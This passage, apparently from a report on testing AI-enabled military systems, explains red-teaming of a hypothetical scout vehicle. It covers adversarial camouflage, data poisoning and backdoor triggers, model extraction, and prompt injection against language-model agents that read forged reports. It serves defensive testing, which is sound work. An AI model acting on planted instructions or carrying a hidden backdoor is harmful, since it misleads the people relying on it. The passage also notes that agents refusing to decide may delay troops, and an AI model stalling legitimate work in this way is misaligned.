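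The independent testers should start collecting their own data at the same time. Under the manual, the programme manager and the test organisations appoint a trusted agent to help build and maintain the data that developers don't see. Collection can be slow because some conditions are seasonal. If the test set has to include trucks in snow and the testers miss the winter, they can't make up for it in the month before the operational trials.

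### What the contract has to secure

The Department of Defense lists the access that testers should seek through the contract. Each item makes a particular kind of attack or diagnosis possible:

- With the model's architecture and trained parameters, a red team can calculate where the model is weakest.
- The training and validation data show what the model has never seen, and whether anyone has altered what it did see.
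- The training methods, including the settings that the developers chose, allow testers to train the model again. Chance plays a part in training, so the same data can produce a different model each time. If a weakness returns in every run, the data or the design is probably at fault.
- Access to the developer's computing environment and version records lets testers confirm which version they attacked.
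- Software emulations, which imitate the equipment, and documents describing the connections between parts let the team start before a vehicle is available.

The manual also lists documents on safety, software and hardware assurance. The red team can use them to avoid rediscovering hazards that the engineers already know about.

The testers can only advise on these terms. If a manager gives up the training data for a lower price, the testers find out two years later, when the contractor has little reason to help.

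The contract should also allow the government to attack the model and keep the attacks that succeed. It should require the contractor to hand over a preserved copy of each version it delivers, and to quote in advance a price and a time for retraining the model if the red team finds a fault. Without an agreed price, every finding could start a new negotiation.

The contractor should also need approval before it changes the model. In 2026, the White House directed agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The stated purpose is to protect the armed forces' access to their tools, but the policy also helps testers, whose results go out of date if a vendor replaces the model without notice.

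The Pentagon moved in 2026 to make vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Even a vendor that accepted any lawful use could keep its model's parameters and training data secret, so the red team would have to attack the model from outside.

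### From training to operational trials

Once a model is trained, the developers' own testers can attack it every day. The government's red team should test each major version, with full knowledge of its parameters and data. Tests at this stage are useful when they find the cause of a failure, such as a lack of training pictures that show trucks from behind. The programme manager uses the results to choose a version for the vehicle or send the model back for more training.

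Testing therefore runs in cycles. The developers train a model, the red team attacks it, the two groups work out why the attacks succeeded, and the developers collect new examples and train again. The Department of Defense expects training and checking to repeat until the model reaches the required performance.

A known danger of this cycle is that if the red team hands over every picture that fooled the model, the developers can train it on those pictures without fixing the underlying weakness. The model's next score will rise whether or not they fix it. The withheld data also becomes less useful as a test when developers keep receiving detailed results from it. The department wants the independent collection to grow over time, which helps. Testers can also describe the kind of failure, for example "trucks whose outline is broken up", without sharing the pictures.

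During integration, engineers put the model into the vehicle, often compressing it to run on a small computer or converting it for a different chip. Either step can alter the model's outputs, so the red team should repeat its best attacks on the version that runs in the scout. Developmental testers and the contractor's engineers then attack the camera, lidar, software and datalink as one system. Some weaknesses matter less at this stage. For example, missing a truck in one frame may not matter if the model finds it in the next ten. Other weaknesses appear for the first time, such as an operator taking over the steering without knowing that the scout has already begun to turn. The findings inform the decision to let the vehicle onto a test range.

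In the developmental trials, a red team tests the whole scout with paint, obstacles and jammers. Engineers record the trials because they still want to know why something failed. The results help officials decide whether to freeze the design and build more vehicles. By this point the red team should have moved from full to limited knowledge of the model.

In the operational trials, an infantry platoon uses the scout, an independent agency runs the event, and the red team behaves like the militia. The contractor's engineers don't step in to rescue the vehicle. The evidence is about the mission, specifically whether the platoon drove into an ambush and how late it set off, and it goes to the people who decide whether to field the scout.

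### Testing after acceptance

Acceptance is the moment when the government takes delivery from the contractor. The scout will keep changing after that, and so will its enemies. The Department of Defense therefore requires the programme manager to plan for testing in service, including the criteria that will set off new tests. For the scout, these events should be on the list:

- **Retraining.** The new model has different parameters, so old attacks may stop working and others may start. Testers should also repeat the tests that the old model passed.
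- **A new sensor or data feed.** A replacement camera may record colours differently, which could make a paint pattern more effective or less.
- **Compression or conversion.** A maintenance team that installs a cheaper computer may have to shrink the model again.
- **Drift.** The scout's surroundings gradually move away from the training pictures, for example when leaves fall or the army sends it to a drier region.
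- **A new threat.** The scout stays the same while the enemy finds a new trick, such as zebra stripes.
- **A new use.** A scout built for forest roads may face different attacks in a town.

Drift and new threats are the hardest to notice because they involve no engineering change that would prompt a test. The manual calls for timely detection of drift, which software can attempt by comparing recent pictures with the training set. Falling leaves change every picture and should show up quickly, but three striped trucks in a month of video would hardly affect the comparison. To find the trucks, someone has to watch samples of the footage that the model marked as empty.

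The Department of Defense also requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon again when a modified version differs substantially from the approved one in its algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures. This rule concerns modified weapons, so an unmodified one that starts encountering striped trucks would not seem to need fresh approval. However, the services must also monitor changes in the operational environment that call for more testing, so the stripes should still lead to a test.

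The amount of retesting depends on what has changed. In the directive, an operating state is what the system is doing, such as driving, waiting for the operator or returning after it loses its link. A table called a state transition matrix lists how the system can move between states. A new state calls for extra tests of that state. A change to the table can require a new operational test of the whole system, because the weapon may now reach a dangerous state by a route that nobody has examined. For example, engineers might need only an afternoon to program an armed scout to go from "link lost" to "continue mission" instead of "return", but testing that change might take months.

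Testers could not run full trials after each change to a model that developers update every six weeks. The manual tells testers to automate as much as they can, including security tests. A library of earlier attacks can run overnight against each new version, and a failure can stop the update. Because the library holds only known attacks, a human red team should also test the system at fixed intervals, perhaps every six months, and sooner if intelligence officers report a new attack.

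The manual also supports reverting to an earlier version when a new one misbehaves. This is a sound precaution as long as testers have kept the attack results for every version, because the older model still has its old weaknesses and the enemy may have learned to exploit them in the meantime.

### How early to attack

Early testing helps because faults become harder to repair as other work comes to depend on them. Moving the scout's camera takes a few minutes while the design is still a drawing. After the trials start, the same move could require a new mast, new training pictures from the new height, a new model and a repeat of every attack on it. The analysts of the XQ-58A met the same problem.

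The argument against early red teaming is that early versions differ from the final product. A red team might spend three weeks finding a paint pattern that defeats the second version of the model, only for the pattern to fail against the fifth. Those weeks would have been better spent testing the final model. An early success can also mislead, because managers may remember that the system passed long after developers have replaced the component that made it pass.

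When to run a test depends on what the team attacks. The radio, the position of the camera, the firms that supply the training pictures, and who can give which orders hardly change between the first drawing and the finished vehicle. Attacks on these are worth running as soon as possible, since the results will probably still hold at the end. A paint pattern is designed to fool a particular model, so its success rate needs measuring again on the version that troops will use. The weakness it exploits may last much longer, though. If the model relies on the dark rectangle of a windscreen to recognise a truck, later versions trained on the same pictures may well do so too.

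It makes sense to look for the causes of failures early and measure failure rates late. A programme that can't do both should be careful about cutting the early work, even though late results look more impressive in a fielding review. A team that arrives only at the end can tell officials how badly the scout performs, but by then their main choices are to accept, restrict or delay it.

### The scout in 30 months and in nine

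Suppose the scout programme starts in March, has 30 months, and can pay for 100 days of red team work. The army then asks for the vehicle in nine months instead, and the red team budget shrinks in proportion, to 30 days. The figures in the table are invented.

| Red team's work | 30-month plan | Days | Nine-month plan | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise and first jamming of the radio | Months 1–3 | 8 | Month 1 | 4 |
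| Review of the draft contract | Months 4–5 | 2 | Month 1 | 1 |
| False labels in a copy of the training pictures | Months 6–10 | 10 | Dropped | 0 |
| Attacks on the trained model | Months 10–16, three rounds | 30 | Months 4–5, one round | 10 |
| Attacks on the compressed model and the handover | Months 17–19 | 15 | Month 6 | 5 |
| Developmental trials | Months 20–24 | 15 | Month 7 | 5 |
| Operational trials | Months 25–27 | 15 | Month 8 | 5 |
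| Repeat of successful attacks after repairs | Months 28–29 | 5 | Dropped | 0 |
| Fielding decision | Month 30 | – | Month 9 | – |

The red team keeps the same share of the schedule, but some tests are cut more than others. Jamming stays almost unchanged because the team can do it in a few days with a bought radio. So does the contract review, which takes one person one day and would be foolish to cut. The team drops the attacks on the labels, which is a tolerable loss when the enemy is the militia, since it has no contact at the labelling firm, but would be a poor choice against a state.

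The shorter schedule harms the model more. One round of cyclical testing takes eight weeks: three to train the model, two to attack it, and three to find the causes of its failures and collect new pictures. Seven months are enough for three rounds and some delay, but two months are enough for only one. After one round the team knows what is wrong with the model, but training a better one would take another three weeks, most of the month that the engineers need for integration. The manager can therefore install either the model that the red team has already defeated or a retrained one that has not been tested against attacks.

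The short programme also leaves no time for winter testing. Its developers and the independent testers all have to collect their pictures in April and May, so the scout reaches the troops at the end of November without anyone having tried it on a white truck in the snow. Extra money could buy more testers and computers, but they would still have no snow to photograph before delivery. Synthetic pictures might partly make up for this, though the testers would have no real winter pictures to check them against.

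The most serious loss in the short plan is the repeat test after repairs. In the long plan, the red team checks whether the engineers' fix works after a failure in the operational trials. In the short plan, officials have to decide a few weeks after the failure, with only the engineers' assurance that they have fixed it. The manager could recover five days for a repeat test by combining the developmental and operational trials on one range, as long as the independent agency still judged the results itself. That would be enough to test quick repairs, such as making old "road clear" signals expire, but not a new model, which takes longer to train than the time available.

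For faults in the model, the army would do better to restrict how troops use the scout. It might send out ten vehicles instead of 200, keep them off snow-covered roads, and have an operator watch the whole video before the platoon moves. These restrictions would slow the troops down, and a late start was one of the losses the planners wanted to avoid. Meanwhile, the red team could run the missing test rounds on the next version of the model, and the army could lift the restrictions as the results came in.

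An armed scout that chose its own targets would also have to go through two senior reviews within the nine months. The Deputy Secretary might waive both if the army could show an urgent need, but the programme would still have to run the tests in only 30 days of red team work.

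## Testing the learned models against attack

In both of the scout's schedules, the red team attacks the trained model before engineers install it in a vehicle. At this stage the model is a file on a computer. Testers can run thousands of pictures through it in an hour and change one thing at a time, so they can rule out a dirty lens or a weak radio link as the cause of a mistake. They can't tell how a mistake would affect the mission, because no operator or platoon takes part. A model that passes still has to go through all the later tests.

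### The four datasets

Testers need pictures that the model hasn't learned from. The Department of Defense's manual on AI-enabled systems divides the data into four sets:

- **Training data** teaches the model. Nobody may use it to judge how the model will perform in operations.
- **Validation data** comes from the same population as the training data. Developers use it to follow the model's progress and adjust the settings that control training.
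- **Test data** measures the finished model. Developers and testers share this set so that they can compare results, and it may also come from the same population.
- **Independent test data** is the set that the developers never see. It has to represent real operations and include both familiar and unfamiliar examples, which may be real or synthetic.

The scout's developers might divide the labelling firm's 20,000 pictures into 16,000 for training, 2,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing. The independent testers would take another 1,000 pictures themselves, on other roads and in other months.

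A shared set can overstate a model's performance even if nobody cheats. Suppose the developers train 20 versions of the model and keep the one that scores best on the 2,000 test pictures. Some of that version's lead is luck with those pictures and will disappear on new ones. The developers didn't use the independent set to choose the version, so the score on that set doesn't include this luck.

Keeping the test set elsewhere also makes sabotage harder. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a National Academies study for the US Air Force, warns that an enemy who manipulates test data could prevent testers from trying important scenarios properly. An enemy who only reads the data can still learn how to make the model fail. If a second organisation holds an independent test set, the enemy would have to break in there too to hide the weakness from everyone.

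The overall score also depends on the mixture of familiar and unfamiliar pictures in the test set. If the scout's model gets 95% of ordinary pictures right but only 20% of those with striped trucks, it scores 87.5% on a set of 900 ordinary and 100 striped pictures. With only ten striped pictures in the thousand, it would score about 94%. The testers should therefore report the score for each group separately. The Department of Defense also suggests checking whether the test set contains the combinations of features that occur in operations. The scout's set might include snow, dusk and camouflage netting, for example, but no picture with all three.

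### How to measure evasion

To evade a model, an attacker who has its parameters can calculate an effective change to the input, while an outsider has to practise on a substitute or simply try some paint. Testers describe the result with three figures:

- **Clean accuracy** is the share of unaltered inputs that the model classifies correctly.
- **Robust accuracy** is the share that it still classifies correctly under the worst allowed change.
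- **Attack success rate** is the share of originally correct answers that the attack makes wrong.

If there are $N$ inputs, the model gets $C$ of them right before the attack and $R$ of them right under every allowed change, then

$$\text{clean accuracy}=\frac{C}{N},\qquad \text{robust accuracy}=\frac{R}{N},\qquad \text{attack success rate}=\frac{C-R}{C}$$

A change to a picture is allowed if it alters no pixel by more than a limit, $\varepsilon$. Let $f$ be the model, $x$ a picture and $y$ its correct label. The picture counts towards $R$ only if $f(x')=y$ for every picture $x'$ that an allowed change to $x$ can produce. Digital pictures usually store brightness on a scale from 0 to 255, so researchers write the limit as a fraction of 255. A limit of 8/255 lets the attacker make each pixel up to eight steps lighter or darker, which a person would hardly notice.

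Suppose the scout's model gets 950 of the 1,000 independent pictures right, a clean accuracy of 95%. The red team then attacks it with three different limits. These results are invented:

| Largest change to a pixel | Pictures still correct | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 855 | 85.5% | 10% |
| 8/255 | 570 | 57% | 40% |
| 16/255 | 95 | 9.5% | 90% |

A contractor could truthfully report a robust accuracy of 85.5% or 9.5% for the same model, depending on the limit set on the attack's strength. The figure can't be interpreted without that limit, so the contract should specify it before testing begins.

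Accuracy also gives a missed truck and a false alarm equal weight. If 100 of the 1,000 pictures contain a vehicle, a model that labels every picture "clear" is 90% accurate. The manual therefore calls for recall, the share of real vehicles that the model finds, and precision, the share of its reported vehicles that are real. The National Academies committee notes that surveillance may need high recall while targeting may need high precision. The scout should be judged mainly on recall, because a missed vehicle can lead the platoon into an ambush.

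Testers can't try every allowed change to a picture, so they usually run an attack called projected gradient descent, which uses the model's parameters to find the direction of change that most increases its error. The attack changes the picture in that direction in small steps and pulls back any pixel that passes the allowed limit. A different attack might succeed where this one fails, so the measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true figure.

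Testers should run several attacks and count a model as robust on an image only if all of them fail, because the attack that is strongest on average may not be the strongest against a particular model. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) reports results for three standard attacks on eight models that recognise military vehicles in radar images. Projected gradient descent had the highest average success rate, at 73%. On one model, however, it succeeded 60% of the time, while a simpler, single-step attack succeeded 65% of the time.

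Formal methods can provide a lower bound on a model's robust accuracy, to go with the upper bound from attacks. The Department of Defense recommends these mathematical techniques in its guidebook on AI-enabled systems as a supplement to physical testing. If they prove that no allowed change can alter the model's answer on 400 of the scout's 1,000 pictures, and attacks fail on 570, then the true robust accuracy lies between 40% and 57%. Such proofs become difficult for large models, and they cover only the changes that someone has described mathematically.

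### What hardening costs

The standard defence against evasion is adversarial training, in which an attack alters each training picture and the model learns from the altered version. This usually makes the model less accurate on unaltered pictures, and the larger the alterations it is trained to withstand, the more accuracy it loses.

*SORA* (2026) measured this trade-off on small photographs of everyday objects. With the paper's own training method, raising the limit from 4/255 to 16/255 reduced clean accuracy from 88% to 68% and robust accuracy from 67% to 27%. Two other methods kept clean accuracy at 84% and 75% at the higher limit, but their robust accuracy fell to 9% and 0%. A buyer who looked only at clean accuracy would have chosen one of these two models, which an attacker could defeat almost every time.

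In *ARMOR*, Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied hardened models for a more military task. They trained three models on 2,747 radar images of ten types of ground vehicle and tested them on 2,425 others, with attacks limited to 8/255. The model with the highest clean accuracy, 97.6%, had a robust accuracy of 75.7%, while another with a clean accuracy of 94.8% had a robust accuracy of 83.8%.

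They also compressed the models to run on small computers such as those on satellites. Compressing one model changed its robustness in ways that testing only clean accuracy would not have revealed. One fast version lost less than half a percentage point of clean accuracy but five points of robust accuracy, while another, compressed for different hardware, became slightly more robust than the original.

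All three models in *ARMOR* had adversarial training, so the results don't show how much it helped. Attacks in *SRAW-Attack* succeeded 70–73% of the time on average, compared with about 12% to 22% implied by Wickramasinghe and colleagues' figures. The two teams used the same collection of vehicle images but tested different models and divided the data differently, so adversarial training may not explain the whole gap.

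Both experiments also altered the image after the radar had formed it. An enemy without access to the computer would have to change the radar echoes instead, perhaps by placing metal reflectors round a vehicle. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022) simulated extra reflections of this kind. Training a model on a limited version of the attack made it considerably better at resisting stronger versions. This is encouraging if developers have guessed the right type of attack, but it doesn't show that the model would resist a different one.

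### Camouflage that works on an unknown model

The limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel suits an attacker who wants to hide the tampering from people, which a militia painting stripes on trucks doesn't need to do. The stripes drastically change the pixels on the truck and leave the rest of the picture alone, so a sensible test would limit the area, colours or materials instead.

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams*, which researchers from Germany's Fraunhofer IOSB institute presented at a military conference in May 2026, comes closer to this. They made camouflage patterns from patches of colour and had a computer move the patches, without changing the colours, until a detector had trouble finding people who wore them. They measured the detector's average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the detector finds people and marks their positions accurately.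 On computer-generated people wearing one set of night colours, the detector scored 0.70 with random patterns and 0.26 with the optimised pattern.

The random patterns are a useful control because they separate the effect of the design from that of wearing unusual clothes. The design mattered much less when the researchers pasted it over people in ordinary photographs, where the score was only 0.02 to 0.06 lower than with random patterns. Changing the colours afterwards removed most of the effect, so an army that copied such a pattern with whatever paint it had might gain very little.

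The researchers designed the patterns against one detector and then tried them on others, including older and newer versions from the same YOLO family. The score fell by about 0.37 on average, although one detector's fell by only 0.18. An attacker therefore doesn't need the exact model, at least if it is closely related to a public one.

This affects the scout's risk ranking. The planners gave painted vehicles a likelihood of 2 because the militia had never seen the model. If the developers built that model from a public detector, a likelihood of 3 would be more reasonable. That would raise the score from 10 to 15, above the score for obstacles, and the camera model would get one of the two trials. The planners should still be cautious about the figure, since the experiment used simulated people instead of real trucks and nobody printed the patterns.

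### From the screen to the printed patch

Printing changes a pattern's colours, and a real camera records it from different angles and in changing light. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) compares computer-inserted patterns with printed ones on civilian cars seen from above. One pattern covered much of the roof, and another was a set of long strips laid on the ground around the car. The table of printed results cites a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so those trials may not be new.

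In digital tests, the strips cut the detector's confidence that a car was present by 86%, and the roof pattern cut it by 73%. In trials with printed patterns and cars parked in sunlight on a side street, the roof pattern left confidence at 25% and 29% of its normal level, about the same as in the digital tests, while the strips left it at 43% and 75%. Woo and Lee suggest that small placement errors and changes of viewpoint disturb the strips, while a roof pattern stays aligned with the car. The digital and physical measures average confidence differently, so comparisons between them are approximate, but the roof pattern was clearly the stronger attack on the side street. It was less effective in a car park filmed by drone, where it left confidence at 51% and 75% in sunlight.

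A team that ranked attacks only by computer tests would have taken the weaker one to that street. It therefore makes sense to take several designs to the field trials, including some that came second in the computer tests.

Woo and Lee also measured mean average precision, a score for how well the detector found the cars. It was 56% with no pattern, 20% with a random pattern on the roof and 6% with the optimised one. They attribute the loss mainly to the optimised designs, and the confidence figures support this, since the random roof pattern cut confidence by only 29%. But the random pattern alone accounted for 36 of the 50 points lost in the detection score, which fits the experience with tyres on Russian aircraft. The detection score is more relevant for the scout, because a truck that the model reports with low confidence still stops the platoon.

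Woo and Lee's result on weather depends on the measure in the same way. Patterns designed under simulated rain, fog and snow lowered the detector's confidence less than patterns designed without weather, and they conclude that adding weather didn't help. By the detection score, however, the weather-trained patterns were the stronger attack in all six comparisons.

Proposed defences include searching vehicle surfaces for unusual patterns and checking whether detections stay consistent from one video frame to the next. The frame check would suit the scout, which approaches a vehicle slowly and gets many chances to detect it. But the check wouldn't help if the model missed the truck in every frame.

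### Data poisoning

Poisoning happens earlier, while the model is learning. According to *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), an attacker who wants a vehicle-sound classifier to mistake trucks for cars needs to be able to change any unprotected file in the training process, such as the labels or the list that assigns recordings to datasets. A labelling firm, a supplier or a disloyal employee could have that access.

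*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) divides data poisoning attacks by their aim. An untargeted attack worsens the model's overall performance. A targeted attack causes mistakes on chosen examples without affecting other results. A backdoor attack teaches the model to respond to a trigger, such as a particular mark, and to behave normally otherwise.

Backdoors are the hardest attacks to find with ordinary tests. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compared wrong labels with backdoors on simple images of handwritten digits and clothes. Wrong labels visibly reduced accuracy. The backdoors worked 97–100% of the time and reduced accuracy on clean images by at most 3.3 percentage points, so a tester who checked only that accuracy might have accepted the model.

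Attacks on more realistic tasks have achieved similar results with less poisoned data. *CIS-BA* (2025) tested an attack on an object detector in which the trigger was a person holding an umbrella overhead. The attack reached full strength once about 0.9% of the training pictures contained the trigger. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026) simulated an attack on a model that identifies types of radio signal. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the trigger worked about 95% of the time, and it still worked more than 92% of the time when the signal was weaker than the noise.

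If an attack on the scout needed the same share of training pictures as the umbrella attack, 0.9%, it would take 144 of the scout's 16,000. One employee at the labelling firm could tamper with that many. The red team can extend its exercise with false labels by training a model on the pictures left after the data checkers have removed what they can find, then measuring whether the attack still works.

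To measure a backdoor, testers count how often the model gives the attacker's answer with the trigger and without it. The rate without the trigger shows how often the model makes that mistake anyway, which a reported success rate may not exclude. *Poisoned Acoustics*, for example, defines attack success as the share of all truck recordings that the model labels as cars, including any it would have got wrong without an attack.

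Testers don't know the real enemy's trigger, and the National Academies committee considers it impossible in practice to try every candidate. It recommends that testers plant a backdoor of their own, set it off and see whether the system's monitoring software detects it. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) lists other defences, which search the training data for poisoned examples, reconstruct possible triggers from the model's answers or remove parts of the network that normal inputs seldom use. Testers can try all of these on a model they have poisoned themselves, but a defence that catches their backdoor might still miss a better-hidden one.

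### Interrogation and extraction

The manual defines interrogation so broadly that it covers ordinary use of a model. A red team will find it more useful to ask the narrower question of whether someone with limited access can learn facts that the owner wants to protect.

Suppose the militia obtains a working scout and shows it photographs of different vehicles. If the model identifies one type of truck from every angle and another only from the front, the militia learns to use the second type and keep its front out of view, without having copied the model or damaged anything. Testers can measure how vulnerable a model is to this kind of probing by counting the queries it takes to find a reliable blind spot.

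To test for extraction, the red team can query the model, say, 10,000 times, train a copy on the answers and measure how often the two agree on 1,000 new pictures. A high agreement rate alone may mislead, because two good models will agree on most easy pictures anyway. A more useful test is to design attacks on the copy and count how many also work on the original.

The National Academies committee discusses a related attack called model inversion, in which the attacker reconstructs training data or features from the model's responses. Limited access to the model can be enough. Used against the scout, it might reveal which enemy vehicles the army had photographed and, by omission, which it had not.

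Owners can limit the number of queries, withhold confidence scores, and train with differential privacy, which adds controlled randomness so that no single training example has much influence on the model. Query limits work well for a model on a guarded server but poorly for one inside a captured vehicle, where the militia can take as long as it likes. The committee also warns that too much adversarial training could make a model easier to invert, so the red team should repeat its extraction tests after the developers harden the model against evasion.

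### Language models that read hostile documents

Suppose the platoon's headquarters uses an agent, a language model that can also operate software, to read incoming reports and propose a route. The attacker may then succeed with a false document instead of having to fool a camera.

*The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) distinguishes two ways of giving a language-model agent malicious instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types them into the model. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides them in a web page, email or other document that the model reads later. Both can work because language models can't reliably tell instructions they should follow from text they should treat only as information. Besides causing a bad answer, the injected text may change which software the agent operates and what it enters there.

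An attack can also succeed without containing any instruction. *SPA* (2026) gives the example of an agent that carries out every step its user intended but sends a payment to an account number the attacker planted. At headquarters, the equivalent would be a report that gives the wrong map reference for a bridge. A filter that searches for suspicious commands would not flag it.

People may not notice misleading documents either. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), ten readers with experience in language research examined ordinary documents and others designed to mislead an AI search system. They flagged only 22 of the 150 documents made with the newest method, compared with 85 and 125 for two older methods. The attack became less effective as the collection grew, because the false documents had to compete with more documents.

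However, an attacker needs to plant only a few documents. In *CamoDocs* (2026), researchers planted ten false documents for each question they wanted to influence. These made up between 0.011% and 0.037% of the collection. A headquarters that measured its exposure by the share of bad documents would miss the risk, because the attacker can target a single subject, such as one important bridge.

Testers need to record more than whether the agent believed the false claim. *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (2026) sorts answers into four groups: the agent adopts the false claim, notices a conflict and can't decide, finds no answer and doesn't mention the conflict, or identifies the false document and answers correctly. If 100 trials produce 10 false routes, 40 refusals to decide, 10 failures to find an answer and 40 correct routes, the agent is deceived in 10 trials but useful in only 40. The refusals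 might be the safest response, but they could delay the platoon.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 78 papers, finds that many existing tests favour defences that isolate or reject outside text, because the test tasks seldom require the agent to act on what it reads. A planning agent has to act on orders and reports, so testers should measure how often it completes legitimate tasks with the defence switched on.

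Another defence restricts the agent to a fixed list of decisions, such as "advance", "wait" or "send the scout again". In *Decision Hijacking* (2026), researchers attacked such a model and, in one group of 468 cases, changed its decision only once. The conditions in that group favoured the defence, since the model had started with a strong preference and the malicious text was part of a longer input. The attacks also shifted the model's probabilities in cases where its decision stayed the same. The researchers conclude that limiting the output doesn't by itself prove resistance, and a successful attack could still be dangerous if the list includes "advance".

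Checking reports against each other is the obvious remedy for false information. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) reviews research on AI that gathers intelligence from public sources. None of the papers it covers offers a complete system that compares sources, traces their origins and detects deliberate deception. Fluent writing and proper citations are poor evidence that a report is honest, because a model trained on professional reports can imitate both.

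### Language model tests in defence

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for language models, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). The Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to it the following month (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). With so many users, a weakness in one popular model could affect many offices at once, though the figure doesn't show how many people use the portal to plan operations.

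Nextgov's *DOD announces completion of pilot to identify medical AI vulnerabilities* (2025) describes a Department of Defense pilot, run by the non-profit Humane Intelligence, that tested language models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice. According to Fox, in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*, more than 200 clinicians and health analysts compared three models. They found over 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases. This shows that people who know the job can find many problems, but the count can't be turned into a failure rate without the number of attempts. The pilot also gives little idea of how a planning agent would handle a forged report from an enemy.

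The Army's Project Griffin aims to build agents that read data from network sensors and respond to cyber attacks automatically. In *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026), an Army official warns that vulnerable agents would enlarge the attack surface. A red team could test the agents by hiding instructions in the network data they read.

Public contests can supply new attacks for such tests. NIST, the US standards institute, worked with the UK AI Security Institute, the security company Gray Swan and several AI developers on a study of a large contest to attack AI agents. Competitors bring more variety than a small team, though they seldom know how a military headquarters works.

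### What automated tools miss

Free software can run many of these attacks. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which IBM researchers started, includes evasion, poisoning and extraction attacks. Microsoft's PyRIT and NVIDIA's garak send large numbers of prompts to language models and score the replies. These tools suit the overnight tests of each new version.

Newer systems also adapt their attacks. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) describes AI agents that develop prompt injections and keep a file on each method. The file records which models the method has defeated, which tasks it suits and where it has failed. The record of failures is useful because a tester who knows that an attack has never worked on a certain type of model won't mistake its failure there for proof of a good defence.

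The tools' results depend on the assumptions of whoever sets them up. A standard evasion attack that can change each pixel by at most 8/255 will never produce a tyre on an aircraft's wing. Some attacks also need to calculate how each pixel affects the model's error, which may be impossible on the compressed model inside a vehicle. The tool may then report a low success rate because its attack doesn't work properly on that hardware, even though a different attack would succeed.

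Automated tools can also score results wrongly. A program can easily check whether a classifier's output was "truck", but it may miss that a fluently written plan sends a platoon over the wrong bridge. People need to read a sample of the results, including some that the tool marked as safe. They also need to keep inventing new attacks.

### What has changed since the 2023 Air Force study

The National Academies committee found that the attacks published by 2023 generally required unimpeded access to the model and were unlikely to be practical against Air Force systems with ordinary protections. It expected attackers to keep reaching AI components mainly through conventional cyber attacks.

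That was a reasonable warning against taking laboratory success rates at face value, but it understated the danger from outside attackers. According to the same chapter, attacks designed on an accessible model can transfer to a protected one, and the Fraunhofer experiment has since measured such transfer with camouflage. Russian crews and painters didn't need a model, a possibility the committee foresaw when it called for red team research on an enemy who uses camouflage without breaking into any network.

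The rules have changed more than the evidence. The committee recommended research into attacks and defences, whereas the Department of Defense's 2024 manual requires survivability tests to include all four types of attack. The 2025 guidebook adds advice for testing during development, with more on generative AI and reinforcement learning planned for later editions. The committee mentioned ChatGPT mainly when discussing insecure code and the side effects of safety restrictions, so it offers little guidance on testing an agent that reads enemy documents.

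It described standard research datasets as inadequate for simulating attacks in operations, and that criticism still applies because both of the 2026 radar experiments use the same standard dataset. The experiments give better evidence on military vehicles than photographs of household objects would, but they don't reproduce a battlefield or an enemy who adapts.

The committee also found that nobody understood well how attacks affect people and AI working together. *SilentRetrieval* offers a little evidence on this, since its readers missed most of the newest forgeries. However, they were language researchers judging documents in a study. A staff officer who knew the area might do better, or worse if tired at night. A red team could test this by planting the same forged report in a headquarters exercise twice, once with the agent's summary and once without.

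## Joining cyber security tests to the wider red team

An enemy can get a forged report to a headquarters agent by sending it from outside and relying on the model to accept it, or by breaking into the reporting system and planting it there. The second method begins as an ordinary network attack, which US weapon programmes have much more practice testing for. They already have cyber working groups, certified red teams and detailed rules, so a programme that wants to test both kinds of attack will usually have to add the AI attacks to an existing cyber plan.

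### The six phases

For years, US programmes planned cyber security testing in six phases. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2020) describes them, from reading the requirements to attacking a unit that uses the system.

| Phase | What goes in | Who acts | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Understand the requirements | Requirements, early designs, threat assessments | Cyber working group, including contractor and government testers | First test plans, and security needs that nobody had written down |
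| 2. Characterise the attack surface | Design documents, connections to other systems | Contractor and government test teams | Routes an attacker could take, and plans to measure their effect on the mission |
| 3. Cooperative vulnerability identification | Parts and prototypes, results of phases 1 and 2 | The contractor's testers, then the government's developmental testers | Vulnerabilities, repairs and repeat tests |
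| 4. Adversarial developmental testing | Critical functions in a mission scenario | Contractor and government testers playing the enemy together | Effects of attacks on those functions, and further repairs |
| 5. Cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment | All earlier test data, the system in a realistic setting | Operational test agency | A picture of the remaining weaknesses, which the next phase's attackers use as reconnaissance |
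| 6. Adversarial assessment | A trained unit equipped with the system, results of phase 5 | Operational test agency, a red team and the unit's defenders | Effects on the mission, and how well the defences worked |

In a cooperative assessment, testers work openly with the system's owners to list its vulnerabilities. In an adversarial assessment, a red team attacks as an enemy would while defenders respond. Programmes do both twice, first to help the engineers and later to inform the fielding decision. The cooperative assessment comes first each time, which saves effort. Testers with passwords and design documents might list 40 flaws in the scout's software in a week. The red team can then find out which of these would let an enemy stop a mission, and whether anyone would notice the attack.

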